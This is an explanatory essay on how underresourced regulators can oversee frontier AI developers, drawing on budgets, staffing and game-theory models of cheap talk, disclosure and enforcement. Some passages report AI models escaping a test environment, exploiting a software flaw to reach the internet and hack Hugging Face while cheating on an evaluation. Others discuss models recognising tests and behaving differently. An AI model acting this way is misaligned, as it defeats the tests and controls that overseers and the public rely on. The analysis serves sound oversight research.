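# How Technically Weak Agencies Can Oversee Frontier AI Developers

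## What oversight requires, and what AI agencies have

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several public bodies have some responsibility for overseeing them, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a testing centre inside the US Department of Commerce, the European Commission's AI Office, and the attorney general of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Many such bodies are technically weak, meaning that their own staff cannot reproduce or independently check a developer's technical claims. An agency can be technically weak and still have a large budget, hundreds of lawyers and the power to impose fines.

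In every industry, firms have some information that matters to regulators' decisions and that regulators lack. Agencies in older industries have often found a way around this. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that the US road safety agency puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The agency therefore does not have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what happened. There is no comparable routine for AI. The developer usually keeps the model on computers it controls, replaces it within months and designs many of the tests itself. There is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, behave in the real world.

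### What a developer does

A developer first trains a new model by running a very large body of text, code and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, while software adjusts the network until it predicts the data well. Further rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and solving problems. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from code written by engineers, who often learn what it can do only by testing it afterwards. An agency examining this stage might need to judge whether the developer has protected the model against theft, or has good grounds for its forecast of what a larger training run will produce.

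Employees usually start using a model well before the public can, to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The California Council on Science and Technology's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists sabotage by AI agents and automated AI research among the risks of this internal use. Outsiders see little of it, and legal coverage can be limited. Uuk (2026), summarising New York Times reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption mattered in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*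 that the models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation.

Safety testing covers dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and bad conduct, such as deceiving users or evading controls. The results depend on choices that a summary can omit. Testers who give a model poor tools or too little time will underestimate its abilities. Recent models also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats this as a turning point for oversight. An agency may therefore learn little from a good score about how a model behaves outside the test, even if the developer hands over everything it has.

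When a company releases a model, it decides who gets access and with what safeguards, and it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. An agency might need to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That judgement is partly technical, but it also depends on how much risk the public should bear, which engineers have no special standing to decide.

### Expertise, access and authority

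Regulatory capacity is what an agency can do in practice, and it has three parts. Expertise is the ability to understand and assess a firm's work. Access is the ability to reach the models, records and people that hold the relevant information. Authority is the legal power to demand answers, order changes and impose penalties. An agency can have any one of these without the others.

The UK's AI Security Institute has expert technical staff from universities, safety organisations and the developers themselves. But it has no policing power, and its dealings with developers are voluntary, as a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint noted in September 2026. Its American counterpart is in a similar position with less money. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation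 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a centre that has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that no developer or federal department is legally required to listen to. When the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

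California's attorney general has the opposite mix of legal power and technical expertise. In September 2026 the office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also has exclusive authority to enforce SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Yet it told legislators that it would need outside consultants with deep technical expertise for investigations under that law, according to an April 2026 agenda of the California Assembly Budget Committee. The EU's AI Office is closer to California's position than to London's. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models and to fine developers that don't comply, but it has few people to examine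 what it gets.

Access can be missing even when the technology is simple. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with statistical training could assess it, but the vendor treats the method as a trade secret. The US Food and Drug Administration comes closest to having all three parts. It reviews evidence before an AI medical device reaches the market, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can order a recall. Most of the devices are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess.

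Rost measures accountability by three conditions taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: an overseer can observe a firm's conduct, require the firm to justify it, and impose consequences. These correspond fairly well to access, expertise and authority. An agency without expertise can still require a justification, but it cannot tell a good one from a bad one. Rost compared six arrangements and found that disclosure can restore oversight where the obstacle is a trade secret, as with COMPAS, but not where the AI is most capable. However, one analyst did all the ratings, and the sample is not enough to tell whether the cause is capable models or immature institutions, which matters because governments can improve institutions.

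### Talking to specialists and doing their work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. "Contributory expertise" is the ability to do the work of a technical field, and "interactional expertise" is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long contact with specialists and can have it without having run an experiment.

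The researcher Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books flights. Earlier tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. An official with interactional expertise, reading a company's report of such a test, would know to ask whether anyone had examined the agent's individual steps, and would probably notice an evasive reply. Finding the mistakes in the agent's records, or designing a test that catches them, takes contributory expertise.

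For much of an agency's work, officials only need to be able to discuss the technology. This work includes deciding which documents to demand, noticing when a company has dropped a commitment, and telling a competent consultant from a poor one. Being able to discuss the technology may not be enough when a company gives a fluent but wrong answer. An official who cannot rerun the test behind the answer can compare it with earlier statements or ask another specialist, but must then accept or reject it without testing it.

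California has tried to acquire both kinds. A 2025 bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to build an AI expertise programme. The office estimated that this would eventually cost $7 million a year for 28 positions plus outside consultants, who would also have taught the office's own AI staff, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 69* (2025). The committee held the bill in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025). The state has since borrowed people with hands-on technical experience. In June 2026 the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit, placed one AI specialist in the governor's emergency services office and another in the state technology department. The first had worked at METR, an independent evaluator, where he helped to review a developer's own assessment of sabotage risk. The council employs both advisers,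 and neither works in the attorney general's office.

### Budgets and staff

| Body | Resources | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | September 2026 | Mint |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | $10 million appropriated, or about $15 million with a loan; less than a third of the UK institute's staff | July 2026 | Transformer |
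| EU AI Office | 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team | July 2026 | Soares |
| California attorney general, for SB 53 | $2.2 million and 8 positions requested for 2026–27 | April 2026 | California Assembly Budget Committee |

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets disagree. The Associated Press put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British, while Transformer gave the UK institute almost six times the funding of its counterpart. Most of the difference comes from what each counted. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, reporting a British announcement of October 2026, converted £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the UK institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million. This is 8.9 times the $10 million American appropriation, and 5.9 times the $15 million the American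 centre has for the year when its share of a two-year government loan is included.

The £120 million was new money for the UK institute, so the gap will probably widen unless Congress acts. A House bill would give the American centre $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, which is slightly more than the UK institute's present budget. More funding would not solve all the centre's problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days, his successor resigned within months, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By October officials were planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing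 agency officials to move to White House*.

For the EU, the share of the AI Office that works on the strongest models matters most, and the available counts suggest it is roughly a quarter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official for the office's 145 staff and the 38 additional posts the Commission has proposed. It also quotes an estimate from Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI that only about 35 people work on enforcement. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Uuk cites a New York Times figure of about 40 in the safety unit. These counts do not cover exactly the same people. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, says the work will probably require more than 150 people. Even if all 38 proposed posts went to the strongest models, the total would be only about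 half of that.

California's request looks smallest when compared with the department making it. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists a proposed 6,093 positions and $1.3 billion for the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs. The 8 positions for SB 53 are about one in every 760, and the people in them would also review whistleblower complaints and prepare a yearly report to the legislature. The Assembly's later budget plan approved the request as submitted. Attorney General Rob Bonta has meanwhile started recruiting. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In a February 2026 interview for Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit, presses xAI investigation*, he described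 his office as "beefing up" its expertise. The following month, the California Department of Justice (2026) posted a job notice for technology lawyers.

### Why the gap is hard to close

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test and evaluate models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". Dagens PS attributes slow hiring in Brussels to the EU's rigid salary scales. The obstacle seems surmountable, since many of the UK institute's staff took a pay cut to join. But the institute could offer them early access to unreleased models and a large group of technical colleagues, and a state law enforcement office can offer neither. Hiring from the developers also carries some risk of regulatory capture,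 in which a regulator tends to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of the firms it oversees.

Agencies can hire outside experts. According to the California Assembly Budget Committee, the state's Department of Justice expected to pay technical experts $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more, for cases under a separate law on social media. The department expected to spend $250,000 on consultants for SB 53. At the same hourly rates, that would pay for 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one specialist's time, to look into companies that employ thousands of people.

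The pace of change makes matters worse, because governments usually set budgets yearly while AI models change within months. Most of SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the money to enforce it was in the budget for the year that began in July. The EU's new powers started in August 2026, but the extra posts to use them depend on the 2027 budget. The American centre received the same $10 million in each of three successive fiscal years while the models it tests changed substantially. A specialist who leaves a developer for government knows how that company currently trains and tests its models, but this knowledge immediately starts to go out of date. Officials who rely on conversations for such knowledge need to keep having them.

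Some regulators see money as the biggest obstacle, though they also want closer coordination with one another. British regulators told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that they lacked resources more than legal powers, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported. The equality regulator's budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. The regulators were speaking mainly about discrimination and other harms from AI in use, which existing law already covers. None of them can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, so they are also short of authority over frontier models.

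### Ways to work around the gap

An agency that cannot close the gap soon still has several means of oversight:

- **Trust:** the agency relies on what the firm tells it, where it has reason to think that the firm would lose by lying.
- **Duties:** the law can impose a duty to cooperate, an obligation to deal openly with the regulator and to tell it what it would reasonably expect to know. Such a duty often accompanies supervision, in which officials may gather non-public information continuously and have discretion over how to act on it.
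- **Pressure:** officials can use informal control, which is influence through requests, warnings, negotiation or reputation, without a binding rule or order.
- **Agreements:** the agency negotiates specific commitments with the firm, which may include voluntary access, permission to test a model that the developer gives by agreement and may withdraw.
- **Disclosure:** a disclosure regime requires the firm to publish or file specified information, such as safety plans and incident reports, for the agency and often the public to read.
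- **Outside examiners:** the agency can draw on a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the regulator and that tests models or inspects safety practices.

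## What an agency can learn from a better-informed firm

Most of these means depend partly on what the developer tells the agency, whether in a meeting, a filing or a test report. Economists have studied such exchanges with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into studies that assume the better-informed party can say anything and studies that assume its information is verifiable, so that it can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Even a detailed test report may be unverifiable to a technically weak agency, because nobody on its staff can check it.

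### Statements the agency cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a well-informed adviser will reveal when its interests differ from those of the person it advises. Economists call this "cheap talk" because it takes no money or effort, binds nobody and can't be verified. Here the adviser is a developer that has finished training an AI model, and the person it advises is an official deciding how much precaution to demand.

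Suppose the risk is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows t. After hearing from the developer, the agency chooses a level of precaution, a. The agency's loss is (a − t)², so its loss rises whether it is too strict or too lax, and rises disproportionately with the size of the mistake. The developer's loss is (a − t + b)², which is smallest when the agency acts as if the risk were b lower than it is. Both sides know b, which measures how far their interests differ.

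The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure in this setting. If the agency took such figures at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.60 and a b of 0.05 would report 0.55. The agency would learn to add 0.05 to every report, and the developer would respond by reporting an even lower figure. Crawford and Sobel proved that the developer can credibly convey only which of several ranges the risk falls in, such as "low" or "moderate". To understate a moderate risk, the developer would have to claim a low one, and the agency would then relax more than the developer wants.

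The boundaries between the ranges follow from the developer's incentives. A developer whose risk lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise developers close to the boundary would switch. On hearing a message, the agency does best to choose the midpoint of that range. The response that the boundary developer wants, t − b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. With the boundaries numbered upwards as t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, this gives:

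tᵢ − b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁) / 4

which rearranges to:

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each range is thus 4b narrower than the one below it. If the top range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this condition is the maximum number of distinguishable messages the developer can send.

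| Conflict of interest (b) | Most messages possible | Ranges of risk they cover | Variance of the agency's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.533, 0.533–0.867, 0.867–1 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.083 |

An agency that heard nothing would choose 0.5, and its average squared error would be 0.083. When b is 0.05, the three messages reduce this error by about four-fifths, even though the agency cannot verify them. When b is 0.25, the agency learns nothing from the developer's statements.

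The ranges are also unequal. When b is 0.05, a message that the risk is low covers more than half the scale. The agency responds as if the risk were 0.267, but it could be anywhere from zero to about twice that figure. A message that the risk is high places it within a band only 0.133 wide. An admission of high risk is more precise than a reassurance because a developer that wants to seem safer has little reason to admit high risk unless it is true. The reassurance still has some value because it rules out the top 47% of the scale. If the developer's bias ran the other way, for example because it wanted to impress investors by making its AI model seem more powerful and hence more dangerous, its warnings would be vaguer than its reassurances.

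This vagueness also hurts the developer. Its average loss equals the variance of the agency's error plus b². When b is 0.05, the loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if the agency could rely on exact figures. A developer therefore has its own reason to want a way to make its statements believable, such as penalties for lying or a reputation built over repeated dealings.

The most questionable assumption is that the developer wants more precaution when the risk is higher. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that talk conveys nothing when the informed party wants the same response whatever the truth is. If employers could judge job applicants only by what they said, every applicant would make whichever claim brought the highest wage. Similarly, a developer that wants the quickest possible release regardless of the risk would make whichever claim brought the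 quickest release. Developers probably have this incentive for some risks but not others. A company would suffer badly if someone stole its AI model, so its interests and the agency's overlap on security. They overlap less on harms that fall on strangers and that nobody can trace to the company.

Even when both sides want exactly the same thing, they may not communicate usefully. Sobel notes that there is always an equilibrium in which the sender's words have no connection with the truth and the receiver ignores them. It is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If a developer expects officials to disregard its reports, it has no reason to make them informative, and the officials then have no reason to read them.

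### Getting more from a conversation

An agency can sometimes learn more by asking a developer to rank risks than by asking how large each one is. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that, under some conditions, someone who knows about several matters can credibly rank them even if they could not credibly state the level of any one. For example, an official might ask a developer whether its AI model poses a greater risk in cyberattacks or in biological weapons. Either answer concedes that one risk is greater, so the developer cannot use the ranking to make both look safe. The result is clearest when the agency knows of no difference between the risks beforehand and both sides treat decisions about them separately, conditions that hold only roughly in AI. A ranking also does not rule out that both risks are high.

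Asking two informed parties separately can work even better. If their reports disagree, the agency can respond in a way that both would dislike, which gives each a reason to tell the truth. Sobel's survey gives conditions under which this produces full honesty, including that both parties' biases are small compared with the range of responses open to the agency. In AI oversight, it is hard to find a second party that knows as much as the developer. The developer's employees come closest, but they may share its interests or fear losing their jobs.

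Several rounds of talk may also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews a result by Krishna and Morgan in which a two-way meeting followed by a further message usually conveys more than the best single statement. The sender first reveals roughly where the truth lies. Random messages then determine whether the meeting counts as a success, and the sender adds detail only if it does. Blume and colleagues also found that a small chance of garbling a message can benefit both sides. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. A sender may be willing to use such a pigeon for news it would not deliver directly, because the receiver cannot tell whether a missing pigeon was lost or never sent.

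These results only weakly support the view that officials learn more from long conversations with developers. The gains come from carefully designed randomness, which no regulator uses in its meetings. The better argument for long conversations is that officials can compare a company's answers over time, which the cheap-talk model leaves out.

### Evidence the agency can check

The agency can learn more if the developer can prove what it says. Sobel credits Grossman and Milgrom with the main argument, which applies even when the developer always wants the agency to think the risk is as low as possible. Suppose five developers have risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each can either prove its figure or say nothing. If all five stayed silent, the agency would assume the average, 0.5, so the developers at 0.1 and 0.3 would gain by proving their figures. The average for the remaining three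 is 0.7, so the developer at 0.5 also gains by proving its figure. That leaves an average of 0.8, and the developer at 0.7 does the same. The agency can then infer that the one silent developer has a risk of 0.9.

Economists call this process unravelling. An agency that could rely on it would hardly need a disclosure law, since it could treat silence as bad news and wait for the firm to disclose. But unravelling requires the agency to know that the evidence exists. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows what happens when investors don't know whether a company's managers have information. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to report, but they cannot prove it, so investors can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news.

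Dye's argument also applies to a developer that may or may not have run a decisive test. Let p be the probability that it has, and let the risk again be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer with a result will reveal it if the risk is below some cut-off and stay silent otherwise. At the cut-off, revealing the result and staying silent must leave the agency with the same estimate, which puts the cut-off at (1 − √(1 − p))/p. If p is 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.59, so a developer that knows its risk is 0.9 can stay silent and the agency will estimate the risk at about 0.59. If p is 0.9, the cut-off rises to about 0.76.

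An agency can therefore learn more from a developer's silence by finding out which tests the developer has run, even if the agency doesn't understand any of them. The official who does this needs to be able to discuss the technology competently but doesn't need to be able to do the testing. If a law required the developer to run a particular test, the developer could no longer excuse its silence by saying it had not run that test.

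Unravelling also fails when the agency cannot interpret the evidence. The safest developer comes forward because doing so sets it apart from the others. But a more dangerous competitor can also file a 200-page safety report. If officials lack the expertise to verify the evidence in either report, both are no more informative to them than unsupported claims. Officials then cannot tell the two developers apart, and the safest one gains nothing by coming forward.

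Full disclosure also depends on the developer and the agency agreeing about which evidence is good news, as Sobel points out. Suppose that a developer can prove its AI model is very good at finding flaws in software. An agency that defends government networks might welcome this, while one concerned with crime might be alarmed. A developer that does not know how officials will react may keep the result to itself, and officials can then infer little about the risk from its silence.

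AI testing is also limited because, as Rost notes, a test can establish that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least that good, but cannot prove that she is no better. This suits a pianist, who wants to seem skilled, but a developer usually wants to prove that its AI model is unable to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Even the safest developer cannot fully prove that it is safe, which is a problem because unravelling has to start with the safest. It can, however, document how hard its testers tried, including how many hours they spent and which tools they used, and an agency can check at least some of those facts.

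### Regulating what only the firm understands

Cheap talk and verifiable evidence both concern facts that the firm already has. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) considers a firm that must also invest in finding out how to regulate itself. In the paper, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm or industry. The firm has most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The agency cannot easily build its own expertise, and it learns about the policy environment only by monitoring the firm's efforts at self-regulation. McCarty's main result is that regulation moves closer to what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex.

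A simplified calculation, not McCarty's proof, shows why this might happen. Suppose an agency writing a rule without the firm's knowledge would miss its target by an unpredictable amount with variance v, while the firm's existing practice predictably misses that target by d. If the agency's loss is the square of the miss, it does better on average to accept the firm's practice whenever d² is less than v. If v is 0.01, the agency will tolerate a gap of up to 0.1. If greater complexity raises v to 0.09, it will tolerate a gap of up to 0.3, even though its aims have not changed and nobody has bribed or deceived it.

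McCarty's result differs from the traditional account of regulatory capture, in which powerful firms buy or otherwise influence their regulators. Moss and Carpenter write in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that this account is increasingly hard to reconcile with the facts. McCarty's result implies that an entirely honest agency can still give the firm much of what it wants. Rules against bribery, or against officials leaving to work for companies they oversaw, would not correct this.

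McCarty's other result is that a firm invests less in self-regulation when the agency's preferences differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will exploit the firm's findings. For example, a developer might spend a year finding out how to monitor its AI agents cheaply. Officials could then use that knowledge to require much stricter monitoring than the developer had planned. A developer that expects this has reason to do less of the research, which leaves the agency less to learn from. An agency that wants roughly what the developer wants will see more of the developer's work, but will also ask less of the developer. This trade-off affects any oversight that relies on a good relationship with the firm.

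How far this applies to AI depends on whether the agency has another source of knowledge. California's attorney general, with eight positions for SB 53 and a small budget for consultants, fits McCarty's assumptions fairly well. The UK institute fits them less well because its staff test AI models themselves, though only with the developers' permission. An agency can also learn by comparing developers. According to Rost, the evaluator METR found that companies' safety policies vary substantially and share no threshold for dangerous capabilities. An official who could not design such a policy can still ask one company why it omits a safeguard that another has adopted. The comparison helps less if all the companies want the same weak rule.

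### When the developer does not know either

In the cases so far, the developer has known the truth. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, objects that people inside AI companies are still learning what their own systems can do. She draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Howell counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act and 101 in the US executive order on AI of October 2023. The order never mentioned uncertainty, and the Act mentioned only legal uncertainty. A word count is weak evidence of how a law works, but her objection is sound, because companies required to document their risks will produce the documents whether or not they understand those risks.

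Suppose the number between 0 and 1 in the cheap-talk example is now the developer's best estimate of the risk, and the true risk typically differs from it by 0.2 in either direction. This adds 0.04 to the variance of the agency's error. With b at 0.05, the total is about 0.056, and the developer's lack of candour accounts for only 0.016 of it. Penalties, trust and disclosure laws could at best remove that 0.016, and only better science can reduce the rest. The agency is worse off under Knight's kind of uncertainty, because the developer does not know how far off its estimate is likely to be.

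Test results are also weaker evidence if AI models behave differently when tested. Suppose officials consider a new model equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a safe model always passes a certain test while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 17%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does, it will pass 84% of the time overall, and a pass will lower the probability of danger only to about 46%. The assumed recognition rate is close to the 80% accuracy in detecting evaluations that Rost cites from earlier research.

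Rost concludes that disclosure loses much of its purpose once AI models can adapt to oversight. Of the six kinds of opacity in his typology, trade secrets such as the COMPAS method are the easiest to fix through disclosure. Disclosure helps less when there are too many systems for the agency's staff to review, or when standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into engineering specifications. AI also has no equivalent of the centrifuges and traces of fissile material that nuclear inspectors can count and measure. The hardest cases are systems that adapt to the tests and companies that design, run and interpret their own tests. Rost thinks the limits of disclosure depend on whether the system or company can adapt to oversight, not simply on how capable the system is. A powerful protein-folding program should remain governable through disclosure because it does not respond to its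 overseers.

Rost's argument is strongest on test results, but he conflates testing with disclosure. He writes that disclosure changes the behaviour being disclosed. In his example, however, the AI model reacts to the test, and sending the results to a regulator afterwards does not change how it behaved. The regulator can also ask for other information, such as how often the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested and what the developer did about it. Although these answers would not establish that the model is safe, they could establish that nobody knows whether it is, which is useful to an agency deciding whether to permit a release.

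Companies that judge themselves pose a different problem. Rost gives the example of Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy, which outside observers described as a weakening but no external body could object to. This was more a gap in the law than a limit on what outsiders can know. A legislature could give a public body the power to demand an explanation, even if that body could not judge every technical detail of the reply.

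Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues more generally that existing forms of oversight depend on overseers and those they oversee having roughly comparable minds. His main case is a hypothetical superintelligent system with authority over people, who could no longer monitor it or judge its reasons. The theory applies less directly to a developer, because a developer is made up of people. Officials can question its employees, and rival companies and academics can dispute what they say. This is how people without expertise normally decide which experts to believe. Rost is right that this method fails if the only expert on an AI system is the system itself. Developers that use AI to test and explain their newest models are moving some way towards that situation.

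Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues instead that because legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed and changing information that good AI rules would need, society should rely mainly on long-standing general law, such as the right to sue for harm. Courts have the advantage of being able to wait for events rather than forecast them. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, which is a serious drawback if the harm is catastrophic. A judge trying to establish why an AI model acted as it did would also depend on the developer's explanation.

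Some forms of control need much less understanding. Rost notes that a regulator can order the shutdown of a system without knowing how it works, if it has the legal authority. The difficulty is deciding when to do so. For medical devices that change after approval, the US Food and Drug Administration can agree with the manufacturer in advance on which changes are acceptable, and anything outside those limits triggers a new review. Rost suggests similar limits for frontier AI, with thresholds and test methods fixed beforehand, but warns that a model able to recognise the tests could stay under the thresholds. An agency could partly guard against this by requiring the same review when a developer cannot show that its tests are reliable as when its model fails them.

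## Why a firm would cooperate with a weaker agency

An official who cannot check a developer's statement can still ask what the developer would lose if the statement turned out to be false. If the developer would lose a lot, believing the statement may be reasonable. The official can trust the developer in this way without having a good opinion of it, but should stop when honesty no longer serves the developer better than deceit. The cheap-talk calculation left this out because it covered only a single exchange. Real dealings go on for years, so a lie today can hurt the developer later.

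### When honesty pays

Suppose a firm gains g by concealing a fact from an agency. With probability p the agency finds out, and the firm then pays a fine F and loses future goodwill worth V. Concealment brings in g for certain and costs p(F + V) on average. A firm that cares only about money will therefore cooperate if:

g ≤ p(F + V)

Suppose a developer learns shortly before a launch that its AI model is better at cyberattacks than it has told the agency. Reporting this would delay the launch and cost $100 million. If the developer conceals it, the chance of being caught is 0.2, and the fine is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. The fine therefore adds only $200,000 to the expected cost of concealment. For reporting to make financial sense, the fine plus the value of the goodwill (F + V) must be at least $100 million divided by 0.2, or $500 million, so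 the goodwill must be worth at least $499 million.

| Case (g = $100 million) | Chance of discovery | Fine | Goodwill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | $1 million | $499 million |
| Detection twice as likely | 0.4 | $1 million | $249 million |
| Detection four times less likely | 0.05 | $1 million | $1,999 million |
| Fine 100 times larger | 0.2 | $100 million | $400 million |

Doubling the chance of discovery helps as much as raising the fine from $1 million to $251 million. A technically weak agency is unlikely to find a hidden test result itself, so that chance depends mostly on employees who speak up, outside researchers, rival companies and accidents.

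Goodwill includes the favours an agency does for a firm it trusts, such as asking fewer questions or accepting its explanation of an accident. Those favours are hardly worth half a billion dollars, so most of V has to come from other people who would react to the news, including customers, investors, employees and legislators considering stricter laws. A weak agency has leverage over a developer mainly when those people believe what the agency says about the developer.

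V also depends on how long the firm expects the relationship to last. Suppose that good relations are worth v a year, starting next year, and that the firm values each year at 90% of the one before, because the money comes later and the dealings may end. V is then 9v, and the developer in the example will be honest if v is at least about $55 million. If it values each year at only 50% of the one before, V equals v, so v must be at least $499 million. A firm that expects no further contact and has no wider reputation to lose has no goodwill at stake, so only a fine of $500 million would keep it honest.

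False accusations weaken the incentive further. Suppose the agency wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability e, and the firm loses as much as a guilty one would. Honesty then lowers the probability of that loss by only p − e, and the condition becomes g ≤ (p − e)(F + V). If e is 0.1 in the starting case, the goodwill needed doubles to $999 million. If the agency can't tell a false report from a true one, p equals e, and no penalty, however large, will make honesty more profitable than lying.

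### Enforcement as a repeated game

The political scientist John Scholz studied the agency's side of the relationship in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984). He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by exploiting the other, but both do badly if both try it. The firm can comply or evade, and the agency can be lenient or strict. When the firm complies and the agency is lenient, both save money and effort.

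The standard textbook scores show how repetition changes the result. The firm gets 3 points for complying with a lenient agency, 5 for evading a lenient one, 1 for evading a strict one, and 0 for complying with a strict one. In a single encounter, the firm therefore scores more by evading, whether the agency is lenient or strict. If the agency instead uses "tit-for-tat" over ten rounds, starting out lenient and then copying the firm's last move, a firm that always complies gets 30 points. One that always evades gets 5 points once and 1 point nine times, or 14 in total, and one that alternates, evading first, gets 25. A firm that knows which round is the last can still gain by evading in it, which is another reason cooperation depends on expecting further contact.

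Scholz found that cooperation depends on suitable sanctions, an agency that both retaliates and forgives, and firms that care enough about later encounters to pass up a quick gain. Forgiveness makes the cooperation condition harder to meet. If the agency restores good relations after two years, V falls from 9v to 1.71v, and good relations must be worth about $292 million a year, rather than $55 million, to keep the developer honest. But a firm that can never regain the agency's trust has no reason to reform once caught.

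### Why start with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite give similar advice but start from a different view of companies. They argue that most firms obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and that the same manager may seek profit one day and act as a conscientious citizen the next. Braithwaite had watched inspections of nursing homes, whose owners have a financial interest in cutting corners. The owners of two generally low-quality homes nevertheless kept caring for residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss, rather than put them out on the street.

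One could add a term m to the condition for how much dishonesty would trouble a manager's conscience, giving g ≤ p(F + V) + m. Fines and inspections affect the other terms, but m can depend on how officials treat people. Ayres and Braithwaite think that treating well-meaning managers as likely cheats reduces it. One nursing home administrator complained to Braithwaite that inspectors from a rival agency always assumed the worst. Managers who share such resentment can also teach one another how to resist the regulator in court, and the agency then spends its budget on litigation. However, an agency that never punishes anyone invites exploitation by firms that care only about money.

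Their solution, responsive regulation, is to begin with persuasion, get tougher if the firm cheats or refuses to comply, and return to leniency when it reforms. They picture the agency's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most of the work takes place, officials try to persuade the firm to comply. Above that come a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The severe sanctions should make persuasion more effective, so the agency seldom has to use them.

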